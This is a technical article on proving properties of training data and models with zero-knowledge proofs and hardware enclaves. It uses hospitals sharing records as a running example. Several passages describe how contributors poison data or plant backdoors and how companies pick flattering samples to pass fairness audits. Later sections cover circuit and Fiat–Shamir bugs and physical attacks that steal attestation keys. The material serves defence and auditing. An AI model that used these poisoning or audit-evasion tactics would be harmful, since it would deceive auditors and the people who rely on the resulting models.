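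*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar trick against regulators. A company gives an auditor a sample of its data. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher. Many rules require at least 0.8. A supervisory authority with access to all the data can then test whether the sample is representative.

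Suppose a model recommends a treatment for 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. The rates are 60% and 40%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the model fails. The company then picks 50 men, 28 of whom got the recommendation, and 50 women, 23 of whom did. The rates in this sample are 56% and 46%, so the ratio is 0.82.

A fair sample would have about 30 such men and 20 such women. Pearson's χ² test compares all four groups with their expected sizes:

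(28 − 30)²/30 + (22 − 20)²/20 + (23 − 20)²/20 + (27 − 30)²/30 ≈ 1.08.

The limit is 7.81, so the sample easily passes as representative. A sample ten times as large with the same proportions would give a value of 10.8, and the test would detect the selection.

Lafargue and colleagues automate the selection. One of their methods weights every record so that the weighted data meet the fairness threshold with the smallest possible change to the distribution, then draws the sample using these weights. They tried several such methods against four kinds of statistical test and identified conditions under which the tests fail to detect the manipulation.

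With a zero-knowledge proof, the company no longer needs to choose a sample. It can commit to all 1,000 decisions and prove the ratio for the whole set without showing anyone a record. But it can still leave out inconvenient records before it commits.

### What the designers claim

Most designers of these systems, including Waiwitlikhit and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, acknowledge that bad data can pass. Sun and Zhang, however, say their protocol lets a trainer prove that its dataset is "free from poisoning attacks". They propose doing this by wrapping statistical tests and data-cleaning methods in zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof shows only that the trainer ran the chosen test or cleaning method correctly. Whether any poisoned data remains depends on how well the method detects or removes it, and Sun and Zhang report experiments only on membership proofs.

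### Proving that a filter ran

Proving that a trainer ran a filter can still be useful. Suppose the hospitals agree to remove any patient whose laboratory value is unusually far from the average for their diagnosis. Hospital B commits to its original table and to the filtered one. The circuit checks that every record the hospital kept passes the filter and that every record it removed fails. Without the second check, hospital B could use the filter as an excuse to drop inconvenient patients.

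A proof that the training data passed a filter rules out whatever the filter catches. An attacker who knows the rule can keep poisoned values close to the average, so a public filter works better against mistakes than against deliberate attacks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so proving that a trainer ran a screen doesn't prove that the model is safe.

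Data valuation scores a dataset by how much it improves a model. If a model trained on data from hospitals A and C is right 80% of the time, and adding hospital B's data raises this to 83%, hospital B's score is three percentage points. A proof can establish that the trainer calculated this score correctly from the committed data, but the score is only meaningful if the test patients resemble the people on whom doctors will use the model.

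### Limiting the damage from one hospital

Checks that cannot find every false record can still limit the effect of the ones they miss. Suppose seven patients each have a laboratory value of 6.0 and hospital B adds an eighth with a value of 10,000. The mean rises to about 1,255. If a range proof limits values to 99.9, hospital B can raise the mean to at most 17.7, and a limit of 40 lowers that maximum to 10.25. Similarly, an attacker can't use an age of 200 as a trigger if the circuit rejects it. The attacker has to use ordinary values, which are more likely to occur in honest records that contradict the poisoned ones.

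The hospitals can also limit each contributor's influence on the model directly. In *SafeNet*'s experiments, an attacker who controlled one of 20 data owners could plant a backdoor that worked every time, and the usual accuracy measures didn't reveal it. The paper proposes that each owner train a separate model. The owners load these models into an MPC, which discards those that do badly on a combined set of test records and lets the rest vote on each new case.

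With three hospitals, a poisoned model from hospital B can decide a case only if the models from A and C disagree. The defence worked in tests when the attacker controlled up to 9 of 20 owners. In one comparison, it also trained 39 times faster than an existing MPC system, because the owners train on their own computers. But no single model learns from all the records, which may matter a great deal for rare diseases, where each hospital has only a few cases.

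### Signatures and later disputes

A signature from an independent source makes it much harder to invent patients. Suppose an outside laboratory signs each patient number together with the laboratory value and the date. The circuit checks the signature without revealing the record, so hospital B can no longer make up readings.

The hospitals need to decide who holds the signing key, because if hospital B's administrators control it, they can sign whatever they like. The laboratory's signature also doesn't cover the diagnosis, and many poisoning attacks require changing only a few diagnoses. The doctor who made the diagnosis could sign it with a personal key, so a dishonest administrator would need the doctor's help to change it. Even with both signatures, someone could send the same blood sample to the laboratory under eight names.

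Commitments also help after something goes wrong. If the joint model starts to misdiagnose a certain group of patients, a court or regulator can order hospital B to open the relevant records and compare them with its paper files. The commitment keeps hospital B from handing over a cleaned-up table instead.

The prospect of such an inspection may deter an established hospital more than any statistical test, since the hospital couldn't produce files or testimony from patients it had invented. It would have little effect on an anonymous contributor or a company that expects to close within a year. The hospitals should also agree on how long to keep the records and salts and what happens if one of them refuses to open its commitment. Otherwise, hospital B could delete its records and salts and say it was protecting its patients' privacy.

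### Testing usefulness on another party's data

Hospital A can test hospital B's data by training one model with hospital B's records and one without, then comparing their accuracy on its own patients, whom hospital B has never seen. Randomly invented records would probably make the model worse. If hospital B's invented records improve it, they must contain some real medical knowledge.

*Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for two parties to do this before they agree to share data. In its example, one antivirus company has a model and a set of test programs, and another has a collection of programs it has labelled by type of malware. The programs are widely available, so only the labels are secret.

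The protocol works as follows:

1. The second company sends its programs in the open and its labels in encrypted form. The encryption allows others to compute with the labels without reading them.
2. The first company trains a new model on both collections. Most of the work takes place on ordinary, unencrypted numbers.
3. Wherever the training needs the secret labels, the companies add random noise to the result before they decrypt it, so that it reveals little about any single label.
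4. The companies learn whether the new model does better on the test programs. Neither of them gets a copy of the model.

The noise makes the new model less accurate than the real labels would, which suits the second company. It can choose a noise level at which the model clearly improves but still has room to improve with the real labels. On a collection of Android programs, the first company's model was 85.7% accurate alone, 88.6% with the noisy labels and 94.7% with the real ones. The paper's results table lists a running time of about 23 hours for the noisy version, plus about 60 hours of preparation, but its text gives at most 11,000 seconds (about three hours), excluding preparation.

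Hospital B couldn't use this protocol without changes, because it would have to reveal its patients' ages and laboratory values. The protocol also assumes that both parties follow it. Asghar and colleagues concede that the second company could lie about how it produced its labels without anyone noticing, as long as it supplied the same labels later.

An improvement in accuracy isn't always evidence that experts labelled the added data. Asghar and colleagues show that if the first party's data are heavily skewed towards one label, adding the second party's data can improve accuracy even if the second party's labels were assigned without any knowledge of the subject. Hospital A should therefore balance its own dataset before using it to judge hospital B's. The comparison would also miss most backdoors, because hospital A's test records are unlikely to contain the trigger.

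### Testing a committed model

Testing a finished model raises a problem of timing. If the trainer knows the test questions in advance, it can train the model on them. Liang and colleagues prevent this by making the trainer commit to the model first:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores to accept.
2. The trainer fixes the circuit and commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
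4. The trainer runs the committed model on the texts and proves that it calculated the score correctly.

The usual score is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who wanted evidence of medical training could therefore require a loss below, say, 1.1. The same circuit can also compare the model's losses for two groups of people or test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

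For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. However, they measured the model's operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the times, partly by interpolation, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models.

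Liang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin. The trainer also sees the test texts, so Hospital A couldn't use real patients' notes without disclosing them. The hospital would also need new texts for the next model, because the trainer could by then have trained on the old ones.

### Looking for unstable models

An auditor can also measure how stable a model is, which may reveal faults that a test score misses. Sharpness is the largest increase in a model's loss on its training data when someone changes the weights slightly:

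*S* = max [*L*(*w* + *ε*) − *L*(*w*)], over all changes *ε* no larger than *ρ*.

Suppose that a model has one weight, *w* = 0, and that *ρ* is 0.1. If the loss is 0.1*w*², the sharpness is 0.001. If the loss is 10*w*², the sharpness is 0.1. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data.

A single measurement averaged over the whole dataset can miss a problem in a few records. If a small change to the weights raises the loss by 4 on each of 250 poisoned records and leaves it unchanged on the other 99,750, the average rises by only 0.01. Tan and colleagues therefore use a measure they call directional sharpness. They make a series of small changes to the weights, each based on a different random batch of records, and measure the sharpness after each one. A stable model stays about equally flat, while an unstable one soon reaches a point where the loss rises steeply.

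In experiments, it reliably flagged models with backdoors and models that had memorised their training data, even where test accuracy and ordinary sharpness didn't. It is also much faster to prove than the training itself. For the image classifier VGG-11, the proof took 89 minutes, while proving every training step would take an estimated 118,671 hours.

This makes directional sharpness a promising additional check on a trainer that deviates from the agreed training, but weaker evidence against a dishonest contributor. The certificate measures the model on the committed dataset and assumes the dataset is authentic, so the results don't show what happens if hospital B chooses records to make a bad model look stable.

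### What each proof rules out

The table assumes that the proof system is sound and that the circuit expresses the claim correctly.

| What the prover proves | Failures this excludes | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records, with no repeats | Blank rows and exact copies that inflate the count | Near-copies and invented patients |
| Ranges and allowed categories | Impossible entries and many unit errors | Plausible false values and wrong diagnoses |
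| Means, histograms and statistical tests | Large imbalances in the fields tested | Imbalances that nobody tested for, and small numbers of poisoned records |
| Fairness ratio for the whole committed dataset | Choosing a flattering sample for the auditor | Leaving records out before committing |
| Membership in an approved corpus | Records that the authority never accepted | Errors in the corpus and a selective choice from it |
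| Signatures from an independent source | Signed fields that the contributor invented or changed | Wrong measurements, dishonest signers and unsigned fields |
| Correct use of a filter | Records that the filter catches | Poison that the filter misses |
| Proof of training | Training on other data or with another method | Every fault in the committed data |
| Score on test data chosen after the commitment | A model that does worse on those data than the trainer says | Hidden triggers and weaknesses that the test data don't cover |
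| Low directional sharpness | Many unstable models, if the dataset is authentic | Forged datasets and backdoors that leave the model stable |

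## What the proofs cost

The time it takes to make a proof depends mostly on the size of the circuit. Engineers usually measure this size in constraints, the equations that the circuit checks, such as *d*(1 − *d*) = 0. A rough formula for the proving time is

records × constraints per record ÷ constraints proved per second,

plus the time to open the commitment inside the proof.

Hospital B's age check needs 16 constraints per record, one for each of the fourteen binary digits and one for each of the two sums. Chang and colleagues timed a similar check for a range of 256 values, which should need about 18 constraints per record, or about 1.8 million for 100,000 records. Spartan, a non-interactive proof system, took 30.4 seconds to prove them, or about 60,000 constraints per second.

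The formula also works for a much larger circuit. The sketched χ² test takes 1,600 gates per record, because each record needs 200 random signs at eight gates each. At 60,000 per second, 100,000 records should take about 2,700 seconds, and Chang and colleagues give 2,602. (They extrapolated their longest Spartan times from smaller runs, so the agreement mostly confirms that proving time grows in proportion to the circuit.)

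Fixed preparation time makes up a larger share of the total proving time for small datasets. HOLMES's interactive proof system took 3.4 seconds for 100,000 range checks and 9.3 seconds for 500,000, which suggests about two seconds of preparation plus 1.5 seconds per 100,000 records. Hospital B would probably wait about two seconds for a proof about its eight records.

### Hashing inside a proof

Opening the commitment can take much longer than the test itself. SHA-256, the most common standard hash function, mixes individual bits, while most circuits work with large numbers. A circuit computes the exclusive-or of two bits *a* and *b*, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. That takes one multiplication per bit, or 32 for a pair of SHA-256's 32-bit words.

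Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, works directly on elements of the finite field. Its main operation raises a number to a small power, which takes few multiplications. Computing *x*⁵, for example, takes three, which give *x*², *x*⁴ and *x*⁵. Poseidon therefore needs only hundreds of constraints where SHA-256 needs tens of thousands. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), an arms control proposal, reports that proving one Merkle path takes 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with a version of Poseidon that hashes eight values at a time.

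Suppose a hospital has committed to 100,000 records with a Merkle tree and wants to prove a claim about all of them. The range check itself took half a minute, but the circuit also has to rebuild the tree, which takes about 200,000 hashes. With Poseidon, each hash takes 300 constraints, for a total of 60 million, or about 17 minutes at Spartan's speed. SHA-256 needs about 300,000 runs of its core function, because joining two 32-byte hashes takes two runs. Each run takes 25,000 constraints, so rebuilding the tree takes about 35 hours.

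HOLMES largely avoids this overhead because its commitments are already in a form the proof system can use. Loading 82,376 bank records with 21 fields each took 0.27 seconds. A hospital that wants to convince outsiders still needs a published commitment.

Outside a proof, the choice of hash function hardly affects computing time. *BenX* (2026) lists about two microseconds for a Poseidon hash, so a computer could build the whole tree in less than half a second.

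### Faster proofs for standard hashes

Recent proof systems have made it much more practical to prove SHA-256 hashes. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents one that works on bits instead of large numbers. On one core of an Apple laptop processor, it proves 42,100 runs of SHA-256's core function per second. Rothblum estimates that this takes about 170 times as long as computing the hashes. At that speed, proving the hashes for the 100,000-record tree would take about seven seconds.

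In August 2026, partly because of such systems, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the foundation was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer in favour of SHA or BLAKE, another family of standard hashes. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, points out that nobody has published a practical attack on Poseidon with its recommended settings. But two years of paid attempts to break it hadn't produced reliable estimates of how hard a full attack would be. The attempts also revealed problems in its successor, Poseidon2, that might require a design change.

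A successful attack could let hospital B open an old commitment to different records. This makes SHA-256 the safer choice for a commitment that must last for decades, if generating the proofs is practical for the hospitals. Flock isn't ready for this yet. Rothblum describes it as a research prototype that shouldn't be used in production, and it can only prove many copies of one fixed circuit. The hospitals would also need to link its hash proofs to their proofs about ages and diagnoses.

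### How many people need to check

Chang and colleagues compared four ways of running the same tests. Each party had its own server with 36 processor cores and 100,000 records.

| Method | Range check, 2 parties | Range check, 10 parties | Sketched χ² test, 2 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proofs | 3.4 seconds | 30.6 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Non-interactive proof | 30.4 seconds | 31.5 seconds | 43 minutes |
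| SNARK | 275.5 seconds | 278.4 seconds | 5.8 hours |
| Everything in MPC | 35 seconds | 43 minutes | 34 minutes |

The second and third rows show two versions of Spartan. Only the SNARK version produces short proofs, but its range-check proofs take about nine times as long to make as the other version's.

The interactive time grows by 3.4 seconds with every additional verifier, while the other two times hardly change. Chang and colleagues expect the non-interactive version to become faster than the interactive one at 11 parties. By the same calculation, the SNARK becomes faster than the interactive version at about 82 verifiers. For a thousand verifiers, the interactive range proofs would take nearly an hour, but the SNARK would take less than five minutes. For the χ² test, the SNARK needs more than 360 verifiers to be faster.

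These figures are from 2023, and the balance has since shifted towards SNARKs. Rothblum reports that Flock proves standard hashes hundreds of times faster than Spartan. If a newer SNARK were even ten times faster at range checks, it would already be the better choice with nine verifiers.

### Memory, communication and checking time

A proof may need more memory than the computer has, even if it would finish in a reasonable time. The prover generally has to store the values throughout the circuit, and in many systems each value takes 32 bytes. With 2³⁰ constraints, or about a billion, a single list of values takes 34 gigabytes, and the prover needs several such lists.

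Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* that proving an approved AI model made a health diagnosis takes more than 2³⁰ constraints. They tested part of PlonK, a widely used SNARK, on graphics processors (GPUs) with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory. The running time rose steeply once the memory was full, and a well-equipped ordinary processor could run faster than their GPU version. Hospital B can reduce the memory it needs by splitting the proof into batches of records, but it must then also prove that the batches together make up the committed dataset.

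Communication is mainly a problem for interactive proofs. The 52 gigabytes that *ZKBoost* exchanged for a small dataset would take about three and a half minutes to send over the two-gigabit-per-second connection that Chang and colleagues used.

Proof size and checking time matter most when there are many verifiers. PlonK proofs are short, and the time to check them doesn't grow with the circuit. Proof systems based only on hashes tend to have larger proofs. Chang and colleagues estimate that checking a Spartan SNARK for their χ² test takes one to two seconds.

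### Graphics processors and general-purpose provers

Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up some parts of a proof much more than others. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes a system where Merkle commitments take up half to two thirds of the proving time. Moving them and some related work to a GPU made the commitments 1.9 to 8.4 times faster but the whole process only 1.3 to 2.5 times faster, because the rest still ran on the CPU. The estimated cost of proofs for 4.45 million account owners fell from $178,000 to $97,000, or about two cents each.

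*ZKProphet* (2025) found that the fastest GPU prover for a given circuit size usually combines parts from different libraries, which engineers have to fit together by hand.

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, saves engineers from writing a circuit for every test. The hospitals write an ordinary program that checks the records, and the zkVM proves that the program ran correctly. This makes the tests easier to write and easier for an auditor to read. But Rothblum cites an estimate that proving a program this way takes 10,000 to a million times as long as running it. If a program checks 100,000 records in a tenth of a second, the proof would take between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

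Each proof also has a high fixed overhead. In July 2025 benchmarks by Starknet, a blockchain network, proving the SHA-256 hash of 256 bytes took between 1.7 and 29 seconds on a large server, depending on the zkVM. Doubling the input to 512 bytes hardly changed most of these times, so checking many records in one run is much faster than making a separate proof for each.

Proving time can depend heavily on hardware. In *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, remix7531 (2026) used a zkVM to prove that one hash-based digital signature was valid. This took 4.1 seconds on a powerful consumer graphics card and more than 14 minutes on a laptop processor.

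Proving an outside laboratory's signatures can take a long time if every reading has its own. According to PSE's *report q1*, a zkVM with built-in support for a common type of signature can prove that one is valid in about a third of a second. At that rate, 100,000 signed readings would take nearly ten hours. The laboratory could instead put each day's readings in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. The hospital would then prove one signature per day and a Merkle path for each reading. With Poseidon as the hash function, proving the 100,000 paths would take about two hours at Spartan's speed.

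### Two rough estimates

HOLMES can test 500,000 records per party with the sketched χ² test in about 277 seconds when there are two parties. A billion records per party is 2,000 times as many, which gives

2,000 × 277 = 554,000 seconds, or about 6.4 days.

With ten parties, each would have to convince nine others, and the same calculation gives 58 days. This assumes the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of records, as it roughly did between 100,000 and 500,000 records. Because the test adds up separate results for each record, a hospital could divide the work among several servers. The test is therefore slow but feasible even for a very large table.

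Proofs about text take more computation if a language model has to read the text. For instance, the parties might use a model to look for harmful instructions in a hidden collection of documents and prove that it found none. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a reply came from a committed model. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second for the model Llama 4 Maverick on one H100, a powerful GPU. Proving took about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

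Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and FlashProve's workload depends on the smaller number. FlashProve also proves many requests together, reaching 111 tokens per second with a batch of 24 but only 17 with a single request.

At 110 tokens per second, a trillion tokens would take

10¹² / 110 ≈ 9.1 billion seconds,

or about 290 years on one GPU. A large company could spread this over 290 GPUs and finish in a year. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, that would cost about $5 million.

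Besides GPU time, the proofs require storage and time to check. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, so a trillion tokens would need almost a billion proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a proof size of 18.78 megabytes and a checking time of about 21 seconds on one processor thread. Together, the proofs would take up 18 petabytes, and checking them would take about 650 years on one thread. Using FlashProve at this scale would first require a way to combine the proofs.

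FlashProve also hides the model's weights but assumes that the user knows the text. To screen secret documents, the prover would have to hide the text as well and prove that it matches the dataset commitment, which would take more computation.

A small classifier would take far less compute. If the work shrank in proportion to the number of weights used, a model with 17 million weights would take about 0.3 GPU-years for a trillion tokens, though fixed overhead would probably make the real figure higher. Screening a training set this way still looks much more practical than proving that a large model was trained on it.

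### Checking a random sample

The parties can save most of this work by checking only a random sample, which they choose after everyone has committed.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is bad. Each randomly chosen record is good with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one bad record among *k* samples is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the records are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.01% are bad, the chance is 3%, and the parties need about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/*f* samples, where *f* is the fraction of records that are bad. The total number of records hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the dataset.

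A random sample of 30,000 passages from the trillion tokens of text, each 1,024 tokens long, would contain about 31 million tokens. FlashProve could process the sample in a little over three days on one GPU. Checking this many passages would probably catch a problem that affected one passage in 10,000, provided that the model recognised it.

Sampling is much less useful for finding a small number of poisoned documents. If 0.00016% of the passages were poisoned, the same share as in the data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the parties would need about 1.9 million samples for a 95% chance of finding one.

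Averages and shares are easier to check because they can be estimated from a sample. A random sample of 10,000 records usually gives the share of women in a dataset to within about one percentage point, whether the dataset has a million records or a billion. Each sampled record needs its own Merkle path, and checking all 10,000 paths would take about 40 million constraints with Poseidon, or 11 minutes at Spartan's speed. The hospitals still have to commit to every record, but they can do that outside the proof.

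### Decimals and trusted setups

More precise numbers need larger circuits, because each extra decimal place adds three or four binary digits to a range check. When Chang and colleagues increased the range from 8 to 24 binary digits, the time rose from 30.4 to 108 seconds with the non-interactive proof, but only from 3.4 to 4.9 seconds with the interactive one. The SNARK's time stayed at about 527 seconds for 12, 16 and 20 digits, then doubled at 24, probably because the system rounds the circuit's size up to a power of two. If so, a hospital could sometimes halve its proving time by removing a few constraints.

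Some proof systems also need a trusted setup. Carolino and colleagues explain that Groth16, a SNARK with especially small proofs, needs a new one for every circuit, while PlonK can use the same one for all of them. Groth16 is therefore a poor fit for hospitals that reveal their tests only after committing, because they would have to run a new setup for each test. Other systems need no trusted setup. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) presents a version of Spartan that relies only on a hash function and would probably resist attacks by quantum computers.

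### Errors in the circuit

A mistake in the circuit can be more serious than a slow proof. Suppose a programmer forgets to check that the last binary digit of an age is 0 or 1. Hospital B can then set the other digits to zero and put any number in the last place, so the range check accepts every age. Honest proofs still pass, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem. To find it, the programmer has to try to prove false statements and check that the verifier rejects them.

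Errors like this occur in professional software. Veridise (2026) audited Airbender, a prover for the ZKsync blockchain network, and found that a missing instruction left some arithmetic constraints unenforced.

The software around the circuit can also fail. Many non-interactive proofs use the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's random number with a hash of everything the prover has committed to and claimed so far. If the hash leaves out the claims, the prover can learn the number first and then choose false claims that fit it.

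For example, hospital B claims that its patients' ages add up to 464 and that four patients are 60 or over. The verifier combines the claims using the random number 10 and gets 464 + 10 · 4 = 504. The claims 454 and 5 give the same result, and hospital B could easily find them if it knew the random number before making its claims.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this type of error in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. An attacker could use the error to prove mathematically impossible statements. Several of these systems come from well-known developers, so a developer's good reputation isn't enough reason to skip an audit.

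Tools for finding such errors are improving. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a program that runs the same code on many zkVMs and reports important disagreements. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

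The hospitals should therefore budget for an independent audit of every new circuit. They can reduce the cost by reusing a small library of audited circuits for range checks, histograms and means, and changing only the limits for each project.

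## Comparison with checks run in enclaves

An enclave avoids most of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires, because the processor runs the check as an ordinary program on the unencrypted records. The auditor then relies on hardware instead of mathematics to ensure that the program ran correctly and kept the records secret.

### Hospital B's age test in an enclave

Suppose hospitals A and C want to run the χ² test on hospital B's four age groups, using an enclave on a cloud company's server.

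1. **Approval.** The hospitals agree on a short program that reads a table, counts the ages and compares the χ² value with the limit of 7.81. Each hospital builds the program from the same source code and computes its hash.
2. **Attestation.** The enclave loads the program and generates a private and a public key. The hardware signs a statement that contains the program's hash and the public key. Hospital B checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with its own.
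3. **Delivery.** Hospital B encrypts its table with the public key and sends it, so that only the enclave can read it.
4. **Test.** The enclave decrypts the table, hashes it and runs the program on the plain records. The χ² value is 5.
5. **Result.** The hardware signs the word "pass" together with the hashes of the program and the table. Hospitals A and C check this signature.

The signed statement in step 2 has to include the public key. Otherwise the cloud company could send hospital B a key of its own and read the table.

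| Step | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the test | The hospitals review a program and note its hash | The hospitals review a circuit |
| Prepare | Hospital B checks the attestation | Hospital B publishes its commitment |
| Move the data | The encrypted table goes to the enclave | The table stays on hospital B's computers |
| Run the test | The enclave runs the program | Hospital B runs the test and makes the proof |
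| Tie the result to the data | The hardware signs the result and the table's hash | The circuit opens the commitment |
| Check the result | Auditors check a signature and two hashes | Auditors check the proof |

### Existing designs

*Laminator* comes closest to this procedure. One Intel SGX enclave runs a Python script that measures, for example, the share of women in a dataset, and signs the result together with a hash of the dataset. A second enclave trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the finished model. If the two dataset hashes match, the auditor knows that the model was trained on data with the measured distribution. This solves the substitution problem with almost no extra computation.

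The machine's owner could still try to swap the file after the enclave hashes it but before the script reads it. *Laminator* prevents this by hashing each file while loading it into the enclave's memory. The dataset hash has no salt, so a hospital with a small table should add one.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test models while letting the company and the auditor keep secrets from each other. The company sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and test data. The enclave runs the program in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall result. It then posts a signed statement with hashes of the model, the test program and the test data to a public log. People who later use the model can check that their answers come from the version the auditor tested.

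If hospital B supplied its records in place of the model, hospital A could keep its tests secret permanently. In HOLMES, by contrast, contributors learn the tests after they load their data. But a secret test can leak private information even if it outputs only "pass" or "fail". For example, hospital A could write a test that outputs "pass" only if a certain politician is among hospital B's patients. Someone hospital B trusts would therefore have to read the tests first, a role Schnabl and colleagues give to a regulator.

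### Speed

For simple statistics, attestation takes little time. In tests of *Laminator* on about 24,000 census records, counting the people in each racial group took 73 milliseconds. Hashing the data and signing the result took another 36 milliseconds, or 0.36% of the total running time. Most of the total went into preparing the data. The overhead was 2.05% for a larger set of face photographs and at most 0.32% for training a model. These percentages exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline was the same work run inside an enclave.

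Each attestation takes about 30 milliseconds, whatever the size of the dataset. A single attestation for a whole table therefore adds negligible time, but separate attestations for 100,000 records would take about 50 minutes.

Schnabl and colleagues measured how much the enclave slowed a model down. They ran a language model with 8 billion weights on four processor cores in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It processed 1.84 tokens per second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside, a difference of about 10%. The cost more than doubled, from $2.61 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, because the enclave needed a larger machine.

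The lack of a GPU mattered much more. An ordinary GPU processed 202 tokens per second for $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The paper describes its prototype as 21.7 times as expensive as a GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much.

Screening a trillion tokens at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens would cost $58 million. Proving the same amount of text with FlashProve on GPUs is roughly estimated to cost $5 million, although FlashProve doesn't hide the text. An enclave without a GPU is therefore a poor choice for running a language model over a large corpus.

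Some newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, can work with an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the cost to about five times that of using an ordinary GPU, or $6 million for a trillion tokens. *Laminator* cites research in which such GPUs ran language models about as fast with protection as without it, which would bring the cost down to little more than $1 million. Schnabl and colleagues didn't test their estimate, and it may be too high given that result and PAL\*M's low overhead.

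### The range of feasible checks

An enclave can run almost any program, so its advantage over proofs is greatest when a check is too complicated for a circuit. For example, comparing 100,000 training images with 1,000 forbidden ones needs about 77 billion multiplications. A processor that does five billion a second would finish in about 15 seconds, while a proof at Spartan's speed of 60,000 constraints per second would take about 15 days. The enclave can also run the neural network that prepares the images for comparison, a step that would otherwise need a separate and much larger proof.

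The same applies to filters that people write by hand. Doctors at the three hospitals might write 200 rules for implausible records, with exceptions for rare diseases, and revise them every month. With an enclave, they could run the new program as soon as everyone approved its hash, whereas proofs would require somebody to turn the rules into a circuit and audit it, or to use a zkVM, which is slow.

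A program can contain mistakes, just as a circuit can. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the enclave technology in AMD's server processors, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. Suppose the age program silently skips every row it can't read. Hospital B could then pass the test using a table with half its rows damaged, and the hardware would sign the result.

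Ordinary programs are easier to read than circuits, but they depend on a lot of other software. The code that *Laminator* hashes includes Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch, and hardly any auditor will review all of that.

### Whom the hospitals have to trust

With proofs, the hospitals rely on mathematical assumptions, on the circuit and its software and, for some systems, on an honest setup. With an enclave, they have to trust certain companies as well. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what users assume about AMD:

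- Its manufacturing process put no backdoors in the chip.
- It keeps its root keys secure.
- The firmware of its security processor has no exploitable flaws.
- Its key service distributes authentic certificates.

Users also assume that whoever hosts the machine won't physically attack it. With GPU enclaves, users must also trust another company. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's version and found proprietary components and undocumented functions, which make its security claims hard for outsiders to check.

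The risks of an enclave check depend on who hosts the enclave. If hospital B runs it in its own building, its records never leave, but it has a motive to forge a result and physical access to the machine. If hospital A runs it, hospital A might try to read hospital B's records. A cloud company has less reason to forge a result or read the records, but it controls the machine. A proof avoids these risks because hospital B makes it on its own computers, which the auditor doesn't need to trust.

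*Laminator* assumes that the party being audited controls everything except the enclave. This is realistic for a company with its own servers, but that company also has the most to gain from a forged attestation and the best opportunity to attack the hardware. The paper leaves the protection of attestation keys to the chip makers.

### Attacks since autumn 2025

Chip makers have always excluded physical attacks from the threats these enclaves are meant to stop, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains. Since September 2025, researchers have shown that such attacks are cheap.

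- **Battering RAM.** Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs limited physical access to the motherboard and a device that costs less than 50 euros. According to the university, the attack leaves no trace.
- **WireTap.** SecurityWeek reports that this attack extracted a secret attestation key from an Intel SGX machine with fully trusted status. It also requires physical access.
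- **TEE.fail.** Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from newer Intel servers and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. With a stolen Intel key, they also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

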